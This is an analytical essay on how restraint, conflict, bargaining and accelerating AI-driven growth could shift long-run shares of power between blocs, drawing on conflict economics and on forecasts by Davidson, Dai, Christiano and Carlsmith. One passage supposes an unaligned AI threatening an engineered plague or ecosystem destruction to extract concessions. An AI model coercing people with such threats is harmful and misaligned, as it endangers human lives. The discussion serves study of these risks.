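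| Decisiveness (m) | Careful bloc's chance of winning | Change in log-odds | Growth penalty with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | −0.11 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 45% | −0.21 | 1% |
| 5 | 37% | −0.53 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 26% | −1.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | −2.11 | 10% |

At m = 2, one contest for everything reduces the careful bloc's expected influence about as much as a 1% growth penalty does over the whole expansion. But slow growth leaves the bloc with a certain 45% share, while the contest gives it a 45% chance of everything. Growth can also matter more than conflict. In the table, a bloc with a 10% growth penalty loses more by growing slowly than by fighting one contest at m = 10 with a 10% handicap.

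A great deal therefore depends on m, and the economics literature doesn't supply a standard value for it. Jia and colleagues call the ratio formula the workhorse of conflict economics, and note that researchers often assume m is at most 1. Researchers do this because it guarantees that the contest has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, so the convention isn't evidence about wars. Hirshleifer thought that a side in battle gains enormously when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, which suggests a higher value. Estimating m from real conflicts is hard, partly because each side takes its chances of winning into account when choosing how much effort to make.

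The result also depends on how restraint enters the formula. In the table, restraint reduces effort, so the exponent m magnifies its effect. Jia and colleagues discuss another version, in which a side's disadvantage multiplies its whole term after the exponent has been applied. In that version, a factor of 0.9 gives the careful bloc a 47% chance for any value of m. Restraint that makes every machine and soldier a tenth less useful probably works like a smaller army. Giving up a single opportunity, such as a surprise attack at the start, might instead lower the odds by a fixed fraction.

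Many conflicts also end without a winner. Suppose two equal blocs have a 50% chance of a stalemate that leaves them as they were, and the ratio formula at m = 1 determines the outcome otherwise. A bloc that puts in 10% less effort than the other then expects a 48.7% share instead of 47.4%, so the chance of stalemate halves its expected loss.

Hirshleifer's main purpose was to propose an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio:

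careful bloc's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays a role like that of m. A side that makes no effort can still keep something under this formula. Hirshleifer thought it suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, while the ratio formula suited an open battlefield where both sides had full information.

If k stays fixed, growth makes a proportional handicap worse under the difference formula but not under the ratio formula. With k = 0.04, the difference formula gives a bloc that puts in 90 units against 100 a 40% chance of winning. If both economies grow tenfold and the efforts become 900 and 1,000, its chance drops below 2%. Nobody knows whether k would stay fixed as economies grew, and if it fell in proportion to their size, growth would make no difference under either formula. Still, a 10% handicap may not have the same effect in a vastly richer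 world.

### When conflict leaves the expected share unchanged

Suppose each side's effort is proportional to its wealth and m = 1. A bloc with 30% of the wealth then has a 30% chance of winning a war for everything. Its expected share is still 30%, but its future is far riskier than it would be without the war.

Smaller wars work the same way if each side stakes the same fraction of its wealth, but not if each side stakes the same amount. With wealth split 60 to 40 and each side staking 10 points, the richer side has a 60% chance of winning 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10, an average gain of two points.

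A higher decisiveness, m, favours the larger side much more. With wealth split 60 to 40, the larger side's chance of winning is 60% at m = 1, 77% at m = 3 and 98% at m = 10. The contest multiplies a side's existing advantage, measured in log-odds, by m. Suppose a 1% growth penalty has reduced the careful bloc's share to 45% over a billionfold expansion, and the blocs then fight a war for everything at m = 5. The careful bloc has only a 26% chance of winning, even if it fights without restraint.

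In such a war, conflict magnifies the effects of growth more than it overrides them. This weakens the claim that growth hardly matters, because growth has helped decide who wins. It also weakens the optimist's claim that a small growth penalty is harmless, because a single war at the end can turn a small deficit into probable elimination.

If the blocs are equally rich when they fight, neither has an advantage in size. Even if the careful bloc fights as well as its rival, there are two ways the war could leave it worse off than a peaceful division would.

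War may destroy part of the prize. If a war between evenly matched blocs destroys a fifth of everything, each bloc averages 40% of the original total. Preparing for war can also be wasteful. In the simplest version of Tullock's contest, each side chooses its effort to maximise its expected winnings minus what it spends. Two equal sides then each spend a quarter of the prize's value when m = 1, and half of it when m = 2, leaving nothing over. At m = 1, a bloc that spends 10% less than its rival is less likely to win but keeps the money it saves, so it ends up only about half a per cent worse off overall. But when the prize is the whole long-run future, such savings are tiny compared with what the bloc might lose.

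Losing everything may also be more than twice as bad as losing half. A bloc whose utility is the square root of what it owns would value a 50% chance of owning everything the same as a guaranteed quarter. If it owned half, it would give up as much as half of its holdings to avoid a war it was equally likely to win or lose. A rival could exploit that willingness in negotiations.

### Settling on what a war would decide

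Conflict can change shares of influence even when nobody fights. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that wars happen even though they are costly. Both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to a division close to what war would bring on average, because they would keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger side would get 60% on average from war, so it will accept any deal that gives it more than that. The weaker side would get 20% on average, so it will let the stronger side have up to 80%. Any settlement that gives the stronger side between 60% and 80% is better for both than war.

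If restraint lowers the stronger side's chance of winning to 60%, the whole range moves down to between 50% and 70%. If the two sides would settle in the middle of the range either way, restraint makes the stronger side lose 10% of everything, even though no war is fought. Someone who measured the importance of conflict by counting wars would miss this loss.

Bargaining theory also explains why strength matters so much in peace. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal models, considers two sides that both know the balance of power. Each does better with a division in proportion to military strength than with war. If neither side gains by striking first, they don't need a binding treaty, because each prefers its share to fighting for more. The survey cites Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

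A careful bloc may do worse than its strength alone would suggest, because it minds war more. If the side with a 70% chance of winning in the earlier example expected to lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting, instead of 10%, it would accept as little as 50%, while its rival would still concede at most 80%. The added settlements, between 50% and 60%, are all worse for the careful side than those possible before. Fear of elimination has a similar effect. In an even contest that would destroy nothing, a bloc whose utility is the square root of its share would accept 25% rather than fight, and a rival that knew this could demand up to 75%.

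Where a settlement falls within the range depends on tactics. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that in simple haggling, the first side to make a firm commitment wins, since the other can only take the offer or leave it. States do something similar when they move troops into disputed territory and make it hard for themselves to withdraw. But if both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands, the result may be a war neither wanted. Baliga and Sjöström show that when a side loses little by attempting such a commitment, war sometimes breaks out. They add that the sides can't agree to ban these tactics, because the tactics are part of the bargaining. A bloc that gives them up on its own makes accidental war less likely, but it may have to settle near the bottom of its range.

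A bloc that values influence less than its rival does can also choose to give up most of it. In Hirshleifer's example of his difference formula, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, in the same units as effort. The first side spends about 66, the second spends nothing, and they end up with 93% and 7%. Given what the first side spends, the second couldn't do better by spending more. If both sides value the prize at 100, neither spends anything and each gets half. A bloc with modest aims might be content with 7%, provided its rival doesn't later try to take the rest.

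Bargaining power also comes from the ability to cause pain, apart from the ability to win. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, modelled war as a series of offers with fighting in between. In his model, fighting never brings a military victory and only makes both sides worse off until they agree. The settlement still depends on how much each can hurt the other, and two fully informed states may fight for some time because each fears a worse settlement if it stops.

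An example using his formulas shows how much a careful bloc could lose by refusing to attack civilians. Suppose two very patient sides each have half of the benefits in peacetime, and each can hold the other down to 10% for as long as they fight. His model can then support settlements that give the careful bloc anything from about 30% to about 70%. If it refuses to attack civilians and can only hold its rival down to 40%, its best possible settlement falls to 55%, while its worst stays at 30%.

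Hurting an enemy has its own dangers. Slantchev notes that during the Vietnam War the American government ruled out bombing irrigation works, even though this might have put effective pressure on North Vietnam. President Johnson feared that such attacks would draw China into the war. Ruling them out reduced American leverage but may have prevented a much larger war.

The sides may still fail to agree if they have private information about their strength. A strong side wants a large share, but a weak side can pretend to be strong. The only way to discourage bluffing is to make anyone who demands more run a greater risk of war. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee peace, even if treaties are binding. Blocs that keep the abilities of their best AI systems secret could easily end up in this situation.

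### Deals that the stronger side has no reason to keep

A division that matches the current balance of power may not last once that balance changes. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that many wars happen because the sides cannot make credible promises when power is about to shift quickly.

Suppose a careful bloc and its rival each have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10% of the prize's value by fighting, win or lose. The rival is about to deploy a system that will raise its chance to 80%, and nearly everything of value lies after that point. If the careful bloc fights now, it gets 40% on average. If it waits, its chance of winning will fall to 20%, and its rival would concede at most 30% to avoid a war. The rival might sincerely offer 45% today, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to honour the offer. The careful bloc therefore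 does better by attacking now.

In this example, the careful bloc does better by fighting now if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Its chance falls by 30 points, and the losses add up to 20. If its chance fell by only five points, its rival would later be willing to concede up to 55%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal that is better for the bloc than fighting now. Sudden shifts in power are much more dangerous than gradual ones, which is the main reason to worry about AI systems that transform military power within months.

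A bloc that refuses on principle to start preventive wars would have to accept whatever share it could get later, somewhere between 10% and 30%. The refusal would lower its expected share by 10 to 30 points, even if it fought as well as anyone once attacked. If the bloc were instead the one about to grow stronger, it would have to convince a frightened rival that it would keep its promises, and a reputation for scruples might help.

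Concessions can themselves shift power, because wealth buys weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Suppose effort is proportional to wealth, and the two blocs repeatedly divide everything according to their chances of winning. At m = 1, a bloc with 45% of the wealth has a 45% chance of winning, so nothing changes. At m = 3, it has only a 35% chance, and concedes until it has 35% of the wealth. That reduces its chance to 14% at the next negotiation. After it concedes again, its chance falls below 0.5%.

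So a small disadvantage can lead to near-total loss through a few peaceful settlements. A bloc that expected this might prefer to fight at the beginning, while it still had a 35% chance of winning. Baliga and Sjöström note that war is not inevitable, because a weaker side may prefer a series of short deals if power changes smoothly with wealth and its rival can keep its word for a while. The weaker side could still lose its influence through such deals.

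Even two equal blocs that know each other's strength may prefer war to a settlement. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), studied adversaries who can agree on how to divide what they have now but can't bind themselves to limit arms in the future. Settling is better in the short run, but winning a war weakens the opponent for a long time, so the benefits of victory accumulate.

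In a simple example, two blocs produce 100 a year between them. In peace each receives 50 and spends 20 on arms, which leaves 30. A war would wipe out a year's output and permanently destroy a fifth of their productive capacity. The winner would then have 80 a year and nobody to arm against, so with even odds each bloc's expected return is 40 a year after the war. Peace is better over the first three years, the two are level at 120 after four, and war has the higher expected return over any longer period.

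Caring more about the future makes war more attractive in this example, which is worrying when the competition is over the very long run. A bloc with square-root preferences would still choose peace, because it prefers a certain 30 a year to an even chance of 80, but its rival might not share those preferences. Arms control could remove the incentive for war, because each bloc would have 45 a year left in peace if both could limit their arms spending to five. They would need a way to check each other's compliance.

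### A small group that threatens everyone

In most of these calculations, a side with 1% of the world's resources can't expect much influence. Christiano considers an important exception in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't usefully copy this threat, because it would risk its own 99% to win at most the remaining 1%.

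The majority keeps 50% if it gives in. If it refuses, it keeps 99% unless the minority carries out the threat. With linear preferences, it should give in only if it thinks the chance of that is above 49.5%. A smaller demand is harder to refuse. If the minority asked for a tenth of everything, the majority would do better to give in once the chance exceeded about 9%. The minority has only 1%, so even if it would lose everything by failing, demanding half would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 2%. But giving in to one group would encourage others to make similar threats, so the majority has good reason to refuse even when a single demand looks small.

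An unaligned AI might be able to make threats of this kind without risking itself. Christiano imagined one that cared only about making paperclips and threatened to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Humans could not make the same threat against it. He added that humans might instead have the advantage, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. He was unsure how serious the problem of minority threats was, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

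He replies that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. This is persuasive if the majority finds out in time and acts together. With 99 times as much effort, it would win a contest 99% of the time at m = 1 and practically always at higher values of m. But stopping a group from destroying something is different from defeating it in a war. A group far too weak to conquer anyone might still be able to make and release a pathogen, and if it kept its plans secret, the majority's extra resources might be of little use.

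Christiano also considers actors who don't care whether the world is destroyed and can therefore use risky methods that cautious actors avoid. He doubts that this gives them much advantage, because it seems easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He says that this depends on the technology of the time and that he could easily be wrong.

When there are two equal blocs, there is no majority to stop one from threatening the other. Suppose the rival threatens mutual destruction unless the careful bloc reduces its share from 50% to 40%. If the careful bloc has linear preferences, it should give in once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival would carry out the threat. It could deter such a demand by threatening to kill millions of people in retaliation, but its scruples may forbid that threat or make it hard to believe.

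## The case that growth itself can leave one winner

If bigger economies grew faster, a small lead would widen by itself, and one bloc could end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone. People who trust in trade and people who fear war mostly agree that growth is a safer way to compete than conflict, but this assumes that an economy's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Under that assumption, a bloc keeps its share if it grows as fast as its rival, and loses share only gradually if it grows slightly more slowly.

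In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies very rapid AI progress, Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. The term is Bostrom's, and it means a lead large enough for world domination. Davidson's conclusions are tentative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

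### How a small lead grows

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy always takes the same time to double, which Davidson puts at roughly 30 years for recent history. If American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, American output will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects growth to speed up after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that can do both the mental and the physical work of humans. Today a country can invest in more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. Once machines are the workers, output can be invested in more labour, which produces more output. Doubling the number of machines would only double output, which gives steady growth. But a larger economy can also do more research, and better technology makes each machine more productive. If that gain is large enough, each doubling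 of output takes less time than the last. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, and t is time in years. An economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, the unrestrained bloc starts with an output of 1, and the careful bloc starts with 0.9.

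| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 53% | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 55% | 2% |
| 90 | 10 | 4.7 | 68% | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 8.3 | 92% | 100% |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 99% | 1,000% |

The blocs' shares hardly change for 50 years, and most of the shift comes in the last decade. The smaller bloc makes no mistakes after the start and becomes about ten times as rich, but it ends with less than 1% of the total. It might have started a tenth behind because it once gave something up on principle. If growth didn't depend on size, that shortfall would leave it with 47% however long the blocs kept growing.

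The two blocs follow the same path, with the smaller one always about 11 years behind. An 11-year lag is worth only a tenth of output when growth is slow, but it is worth many doublings when output doubles in months. If both blocs are doubling at the same steady pace, then

leader's output / laggard's output = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Davidson gives a similar example in a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

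Delays that do little harm today could therefore do serious harm if growth speeds up. A bloc that tests each new technology for six months keeps 49% of combined wealth when both economies grow at 10% a year. If both economies doubled every month, the bloc would be six doublings behind and have about 1.5%.

The equation has to fail before year 100, when it gives the larger bloc infinite output. One limit is how fast machines can build more machines. In the equation, the larger bloc's output is doubling every 25 days by year 99.9. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, though he estimates about a year for the period just after AGI. Even if output could never double in less than a year, the larger bloc would reach that speed with about 90% of combined output and would keep pulling ahead while the smaller one was still accelerating. The smaller bloc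 would eventually be 11 doublings behind, with less than 0.1% of combined output, provided that energy and materials could support a 150,000-fold expansion by the larger bloc.

### Trade and supply chains

The equation also assumes that each country grows alone. Davidson replies that countries that trade extensively with each other grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, their 75% would outgrow its 25%. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

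Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, raising the American share of world output from 25% to about 73%. The same growth would take China from a fifth to two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from so small a share that 92% of world output was still produced elsewhere in 1900.

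An alliance might not need to increase its share of world output, because Davidson says that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. That figure depends on which countries count as allies and how one compares prices between countries. Shulman's round figures for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan add up to only about a third.

Even a bloc with more than half of world output would depend on things it doesn't make. Advanced computer chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML knows. He supposes that if the leader suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total and could outgrow the others. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate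 terms that kept it ahead. If economies were doubling every few weeks, a few weeks of slower growth might seem a minor loss.

This works only if the break hurts the leader no more than it hurts everyone else. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output. If it loses two thirds of its output while the rest of the world loses one third, its share drops to about 43%, and the others are on course to outgrow it. Davidson doesn't consider such unequal losses. The leader would depend on foreign factories and raw materials, while the others would depend on its AI, and nobody knows which side would find substitutes faster.

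### Whether laggards could copy the leader

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to make discoveries, while those behind can buy its products, take them apart and learn from them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

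He also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI would be most valuable when combined with them. An American system might show workers in an existing German factory how to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. A company that sells technology abroad keeps the revenue, while the whole country bears the loss of national share. Only the government would have a reason to stop such sales, and stopping them would make the country poorer in the short run.

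Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the comments under Davidson's post that if AI let the leader progress 100 times faster than normal, its rivals' engineers would still need months or years to take a product apart and reproduce it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also argued that leaks would stop, because the secrets would be held by AI systems in a data centre, which a rival can't recruit as it would a human employee. He had previously sketched, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, how one project might get between about four months and three years ahead of everyone else.

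Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. He turned out to be assuming that both sides had powerful AI, while Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader did. Davidson suggested that a six-month lead during a very rapid improvement in AI software might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He conceded that copying could well be too slow in that case.

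He still thought laggards might recover once software stopped improving so quickly. Their AI would then be about as good as the leader's, perhaps years before the leader had rebuilt its industry. Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy. He thought even a small country with such a lead might outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The main dispute is over how long it takes to turn better software into factories.

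### Whether the winning bloc would hold together

If 51 out of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Seven such rounds would leave a bloc of two. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody is left behind, just as owners who fear one another might protect an outsider's property.

Davidson finds this interesting but doubts it would stop a determined bloc. Its members might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that gave them no reason to split again. If the bloc was a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away. The members might also use AI to make promises that nobody could break. His replies work best for a bloc with a strong central authority, which is also the kind of bloc best placed to stop its companies from selling technology abroad.

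He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, or a bloc around it, could probably outgrow the rest of the world. It would need more than half of world output, a willingness to accept short-term losses, and a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He isn't sure that any government would make that effort. A small group that had seized power might, but he thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would together extend today's chip export restrictions in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

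Restraint could therefore reduce a bloc's share in two ways. A careful bloc that lagged behind might lose almost everything, while one in the lead might choose to give up some of its share rather than shut others out. Davidson thinks many Americans would dislike excluding friendly democracies merely to dominate them.

A country that saw itself falling behind might also attack while it still could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this fear of being overtaken to the view, held by writers since Thucydides, that uneven growth causes wars by shifting power. If outgrowing the world takes years and everyone can see it happening, growth may lead to war. But economic size doesn't translate directly into control. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States can't dictate to it. A bloc with 1% of world output and a secure nuclear arsenal might keep its territory,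 though it would have little say over resources elsewhere.

### An economy run by one AI

Davidson's leader has to act as a single agent, even when its own companies would profit by selling abroad. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai 2019) describes how AI could make that possible. Large companies already have advantages, since they can spread fixed costs over more customers and often benefit from larger networks. But they stop growing because their employees want different things, so managers have to monitor staff and departments hide information from one another. The costs of these problems rise faster than the number of employees.

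If every worker were a copy of an AI loyal to the chief executive, most of those costs would disappear. Dai saw no reason, judging by output alone, why one AI shouldn't run the entire economy. He thought some countries might notice this and hand all their productive resources to one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader. They could then outcompete countries that refused.

If he is right, a country that wants many independent owners and human managers grows more slowly than it otherwise could. If it started level with its rival and its growth rate were one-tenth lower, it would hold about 11% of their combined wealth by the time the rival had grown a billionfold. Its share would be even smaller if growth sped up with size. The slower country could survive if nobody attacked it, and its citizens might live well and vote freely, but they would have less and less influence over the rest of the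 universe.

Dai's argument is strongest for costs that come from conflicting aims. Planners also make mistakes, and copies of one AI might all make the same mistake, whereas rival companies try different approaches and the worst ones fail. Many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform market economies, and it didn't. But an advanced AI would plan far better than any Soviet ministry, so that failure is only weak evidence against his argument.

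A single company could benefit from the same unity, and Davidson considers whether one could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company has nine months before others catch up, doubling its capital every month would bring it to $512 trillion, but growing at one doubling a year would bring it to only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson calls the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He later raised his estimate, because the race to build factories could begin after AI software had improved enormously.

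### Why a temporary lead could become permanent

A lead in technology lasts only while there is more technology to discover. Once the leader has the best machines that physics allows, its growth slows and the laggard can catch up. In the lag formula, if the doubling time is 1,000 years, an 11-year lag gives the leader almost no advantage. Two blocs with the same technology then differ only in the sunlight, materials and territory they control.

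Growth could reach such limits fairly soon. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) argues that AI could raise the growth rate of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. The time until energy runs out is inversely proportional to the growth rate. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as humanity now uses. At 3% growth, total energy use would reach that level in about 300 years, and at 15% in about 60. To grow much further, people would have to collect sunlight that misses the Earth.

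The timing of this move into space could fix shares permanently. Suppose two blocs own equal parts of the Earth, but the leader temporarily produces 90% of output, and each bloc claims sunlight in proportion to its output. The leader gets 90% of the Sun's energy. Even after the laggard's technology catches up, it has only 10% of the energy, and its half of the Earth adds almost nothing because so little of the Sun's light falls there. If both blocs had waited until their technology was equal, each could have claimed half.

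In this example, expansion into space makes an existing inequality permanent without creating a new one. Davidson is more confident in this claim than in the claim that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system, because other countries would have strong reasons to resist. The leading country might try to reassure them by promising never to interfere on their territory.

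### Who gets the unclaimed resources

Whether claims in space would match existing shares of wealth depends partly on who starts first. Suppose two blocs build solar collectors in space, and each uses its existing collectors to make more. If they start together, invest in proportion to their wealth and expand equally fast, a 60:40 split of wealth on Earth becomes a 60:40 split in space. If they instead invest equal amounts but one starts a year earlier, and the collectors double every year, the early starter has two thirds when everything has been claimed. A three-year head start gives it 89%. If the collectors double every month, a one-year head start gives it 99.98%.

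The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* applies similar reasoning to a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Its author thinks construction might start between 2035 and 2060, using material from asteroids. In one calculation, the builder's collecting area grows 80-fold in four years, so if the first country spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first builder could also put panels closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' panels. The author gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide such a project at first by passing it off as asteroid mining.

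The law would do little to prevent this. The author notes that American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, allow asteroid mining, and that nothing forbids anyone from collecting most of the Sun's energy.

Readers of the post doubted that a country would get such a head start. One argued that a country able to run self-replicating factories in space could also run them on Earth, and so could its rivals, who wouldn't sit idle for a year. Another likened the gap between today's space technology and the proposed factories to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing it, this reader argued, would take more effort than the Apollo programme and would be hard to hide.

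Davidson commented that economies might have enough room to grow on Earth for one country to win before space mattered. His equation supports this, at least if energy use rises in line with output. The larger bloc reaches 99% of output after growing a thousandfold, well within the 9,000-fold limit set by sunlight on Earth. But that lead could fade, so the post's concern about space may be justified even if no country needs space to pull ahead.

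A country's existing rockets could matter more than its wealth. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying. If early claims in space followed launch capacity, a country with a quarter of world output could take nearly everything. Davidson and Parrack consider whether the United States could lock rivals out, and how rivals might respond by jamming signals, hacking satellites or striking launch sites. They also ask whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it, in which case a great deal could depend on one government's restraint.

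### Values that favour expansion

In the contests so far, the winner happens to be ahead in size, technology or timing. Carlsmith worries that some values could themselves give their holders an advantage. He imagines "locusts" that would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, and that have no other use for what they gather. Even an AI that only wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would have a reason not to burn it.

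Locusts are a different problem from a wasteful race to settle space, because everyone in such a race would like it to stop. Carlsmith's example is Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Suppose two groups are competing for 100 star systems. If neither burns anything, each gets 50. If only one group burns 30% of every system for extra speed, it can reach 80 systems and keep the equivalent of 56 intact ones, while its rival gets 20. If both burn 30%, each reaches 50 and keeps the equivalent of 35.

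Each group does better by burning, regardless of what the other does. It gets 56 instead of 50 if the other doesn't burn, and 35 instead of 20 if the other does. But both would prefer a treaty that gave them 50 each to a race that left them with 35 each. The difficulty is enforcing the treaty, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will help.

Locusts would have no reason to join a treaty against waste, because they want to burn the resources. Carlsmith thinks arms control would also fail, because they like building weapons. He concludes that everyone else would have to stop such values from arising or becoming powerful, perhaps by limiting military build-ups, reproduction or settlement in space. He finds these remedies frightening too, because the authority that enforced them could become tyrannical or stop society from changing.

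He may give up on bargaining too quickly. If locusts care only about their total consumption, the two sides could agree on a border. The locusts could burn all 50 systems on their side, and the others would keep 50 intact systems instead of the equivalent of 35. The locusts would have no reason to prefer a race, since they would also get 50 that way. A border would not satisfy locusts that wanted to expand without limit or expected to win more than half.

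When questioned after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that his choice of opponent was "a little cheat-sy". He had picked the values most likely to defeat good ones, and real competitors might never have them. But he thinks milder versions of those values could arise gradually. People and organisations seek power to achieve other things, and those who come to want it for its own sake may compete slightly better. This is a possible answer to Christiano's question about what would put Critch's power-seekers ahead, though it does not show that the advantage would be large.

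### If defence has the advantage in space

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought locusts would probably do less damage than Carlsmith feared, and put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. An attacker would need a lot of time and energy to cross the distances between systems, so whoever reached a system first could defend it with a small part of that system's resources unless the attacker spent far more. On this estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. That figure implies locusts would do little harm if defence had the advantage and would ruin almost everything if it didn't.

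The commenter acknowledged some weaknesses in the argument. The most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't move fast enough to dodge attacks. An actor might also start a destructive chain reaction. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that some civilisation could cause it. If so, even a tiny group might be able to threaten everyone, however well others defended their territory.

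An advantage for defence would also make it more important to arrive first, because it would protect whatever a faster rival had already claimed as well as the careful bloc's existing territory. A 90% share of the solar system would be hard to reverse if an attack would always take more resources than the other side could spare.

Another comment on Carlsmith's talk raised the possibility of a race to launch space probes, in which people who wanted more time to think would fall behind. Shulman's plan to send the probes first and give them instructions later would avoid most of that delay. But it would not help a bloc that wanted safeguards against locusts and vacuum decay in place before anyone launched.

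## Whether wars change who holds power or confirm what growth had decided

A war has its own effect on long-run influence only if it shifts shares of influence in a way that earlier growth had not already decided and later growth does not soon undo. If rich states nearly always beat poor ones, and defeated states regain their old position within a generation, wars mostly confirm what growth had decided. If poorer sides often win, or some losers never recover, conflict matters a great deal in its own right. The evidence comes mainly from wars of the past two centuries, with a few important earlier cases.

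### How well wealth predicts the winner

Researchers usually measure a state's power by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, or by the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages its shares of the world's population, city-dwellers, energy use, iron and steel, soldiers and military spending. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley objected that both measures count gross resources, ignoring what a country must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people before it can use anything against an enemy. He multiplied GDP by GDP per head as a rough measure of what is left over. When he tested this measure on about two centuries of international disputes and wars, it predicted the winner more often than the older ones did.

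The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's output in 1870 was almost twice Britain's, but that British output per head was six times China's. On Beckley's measure, Britain was therefore ahead by about three to one, which fits its victory in the Second Opium War ten years earlier much better than total output does.

If Beckley is right, slow growth weakens a bloc in war more than its output suggests, because output enters his measure twice. Suppose two blocs have equal populations and the careful one has fallen to 45% of their combined output. It produces 82% as much as its rival but scores only 67% as high on his measure.

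Beckley had earlier compared wealth with other explanations of military success. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that democracy and Western culture no longer explained why some armies fight better once he held GDP per head constant. They had seemed to explain it only because they tend to accompany economic development. A poor country can spend heavily on its army and still lack the equipment and educated leaders to use it well. He treated the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception.

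Stephen Biddle reached a different answer in *Military Power* (2004) by studying how armies fight. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts that he sorted earlier theories of victory by whether they credit numbers, technology or *force employment*, the way commanders use the troops and weapons they have. He found that the usual measures of material strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars only a little better than a coin toss. His own explanation emphasises methods that European armies developed late in the First World War to survive modern firepower. Troops spread out, use cover, coordinate infantry with artillery and keep reserves well behind the front. An army that can't do this may lose its advantage in numbers before it can use it.

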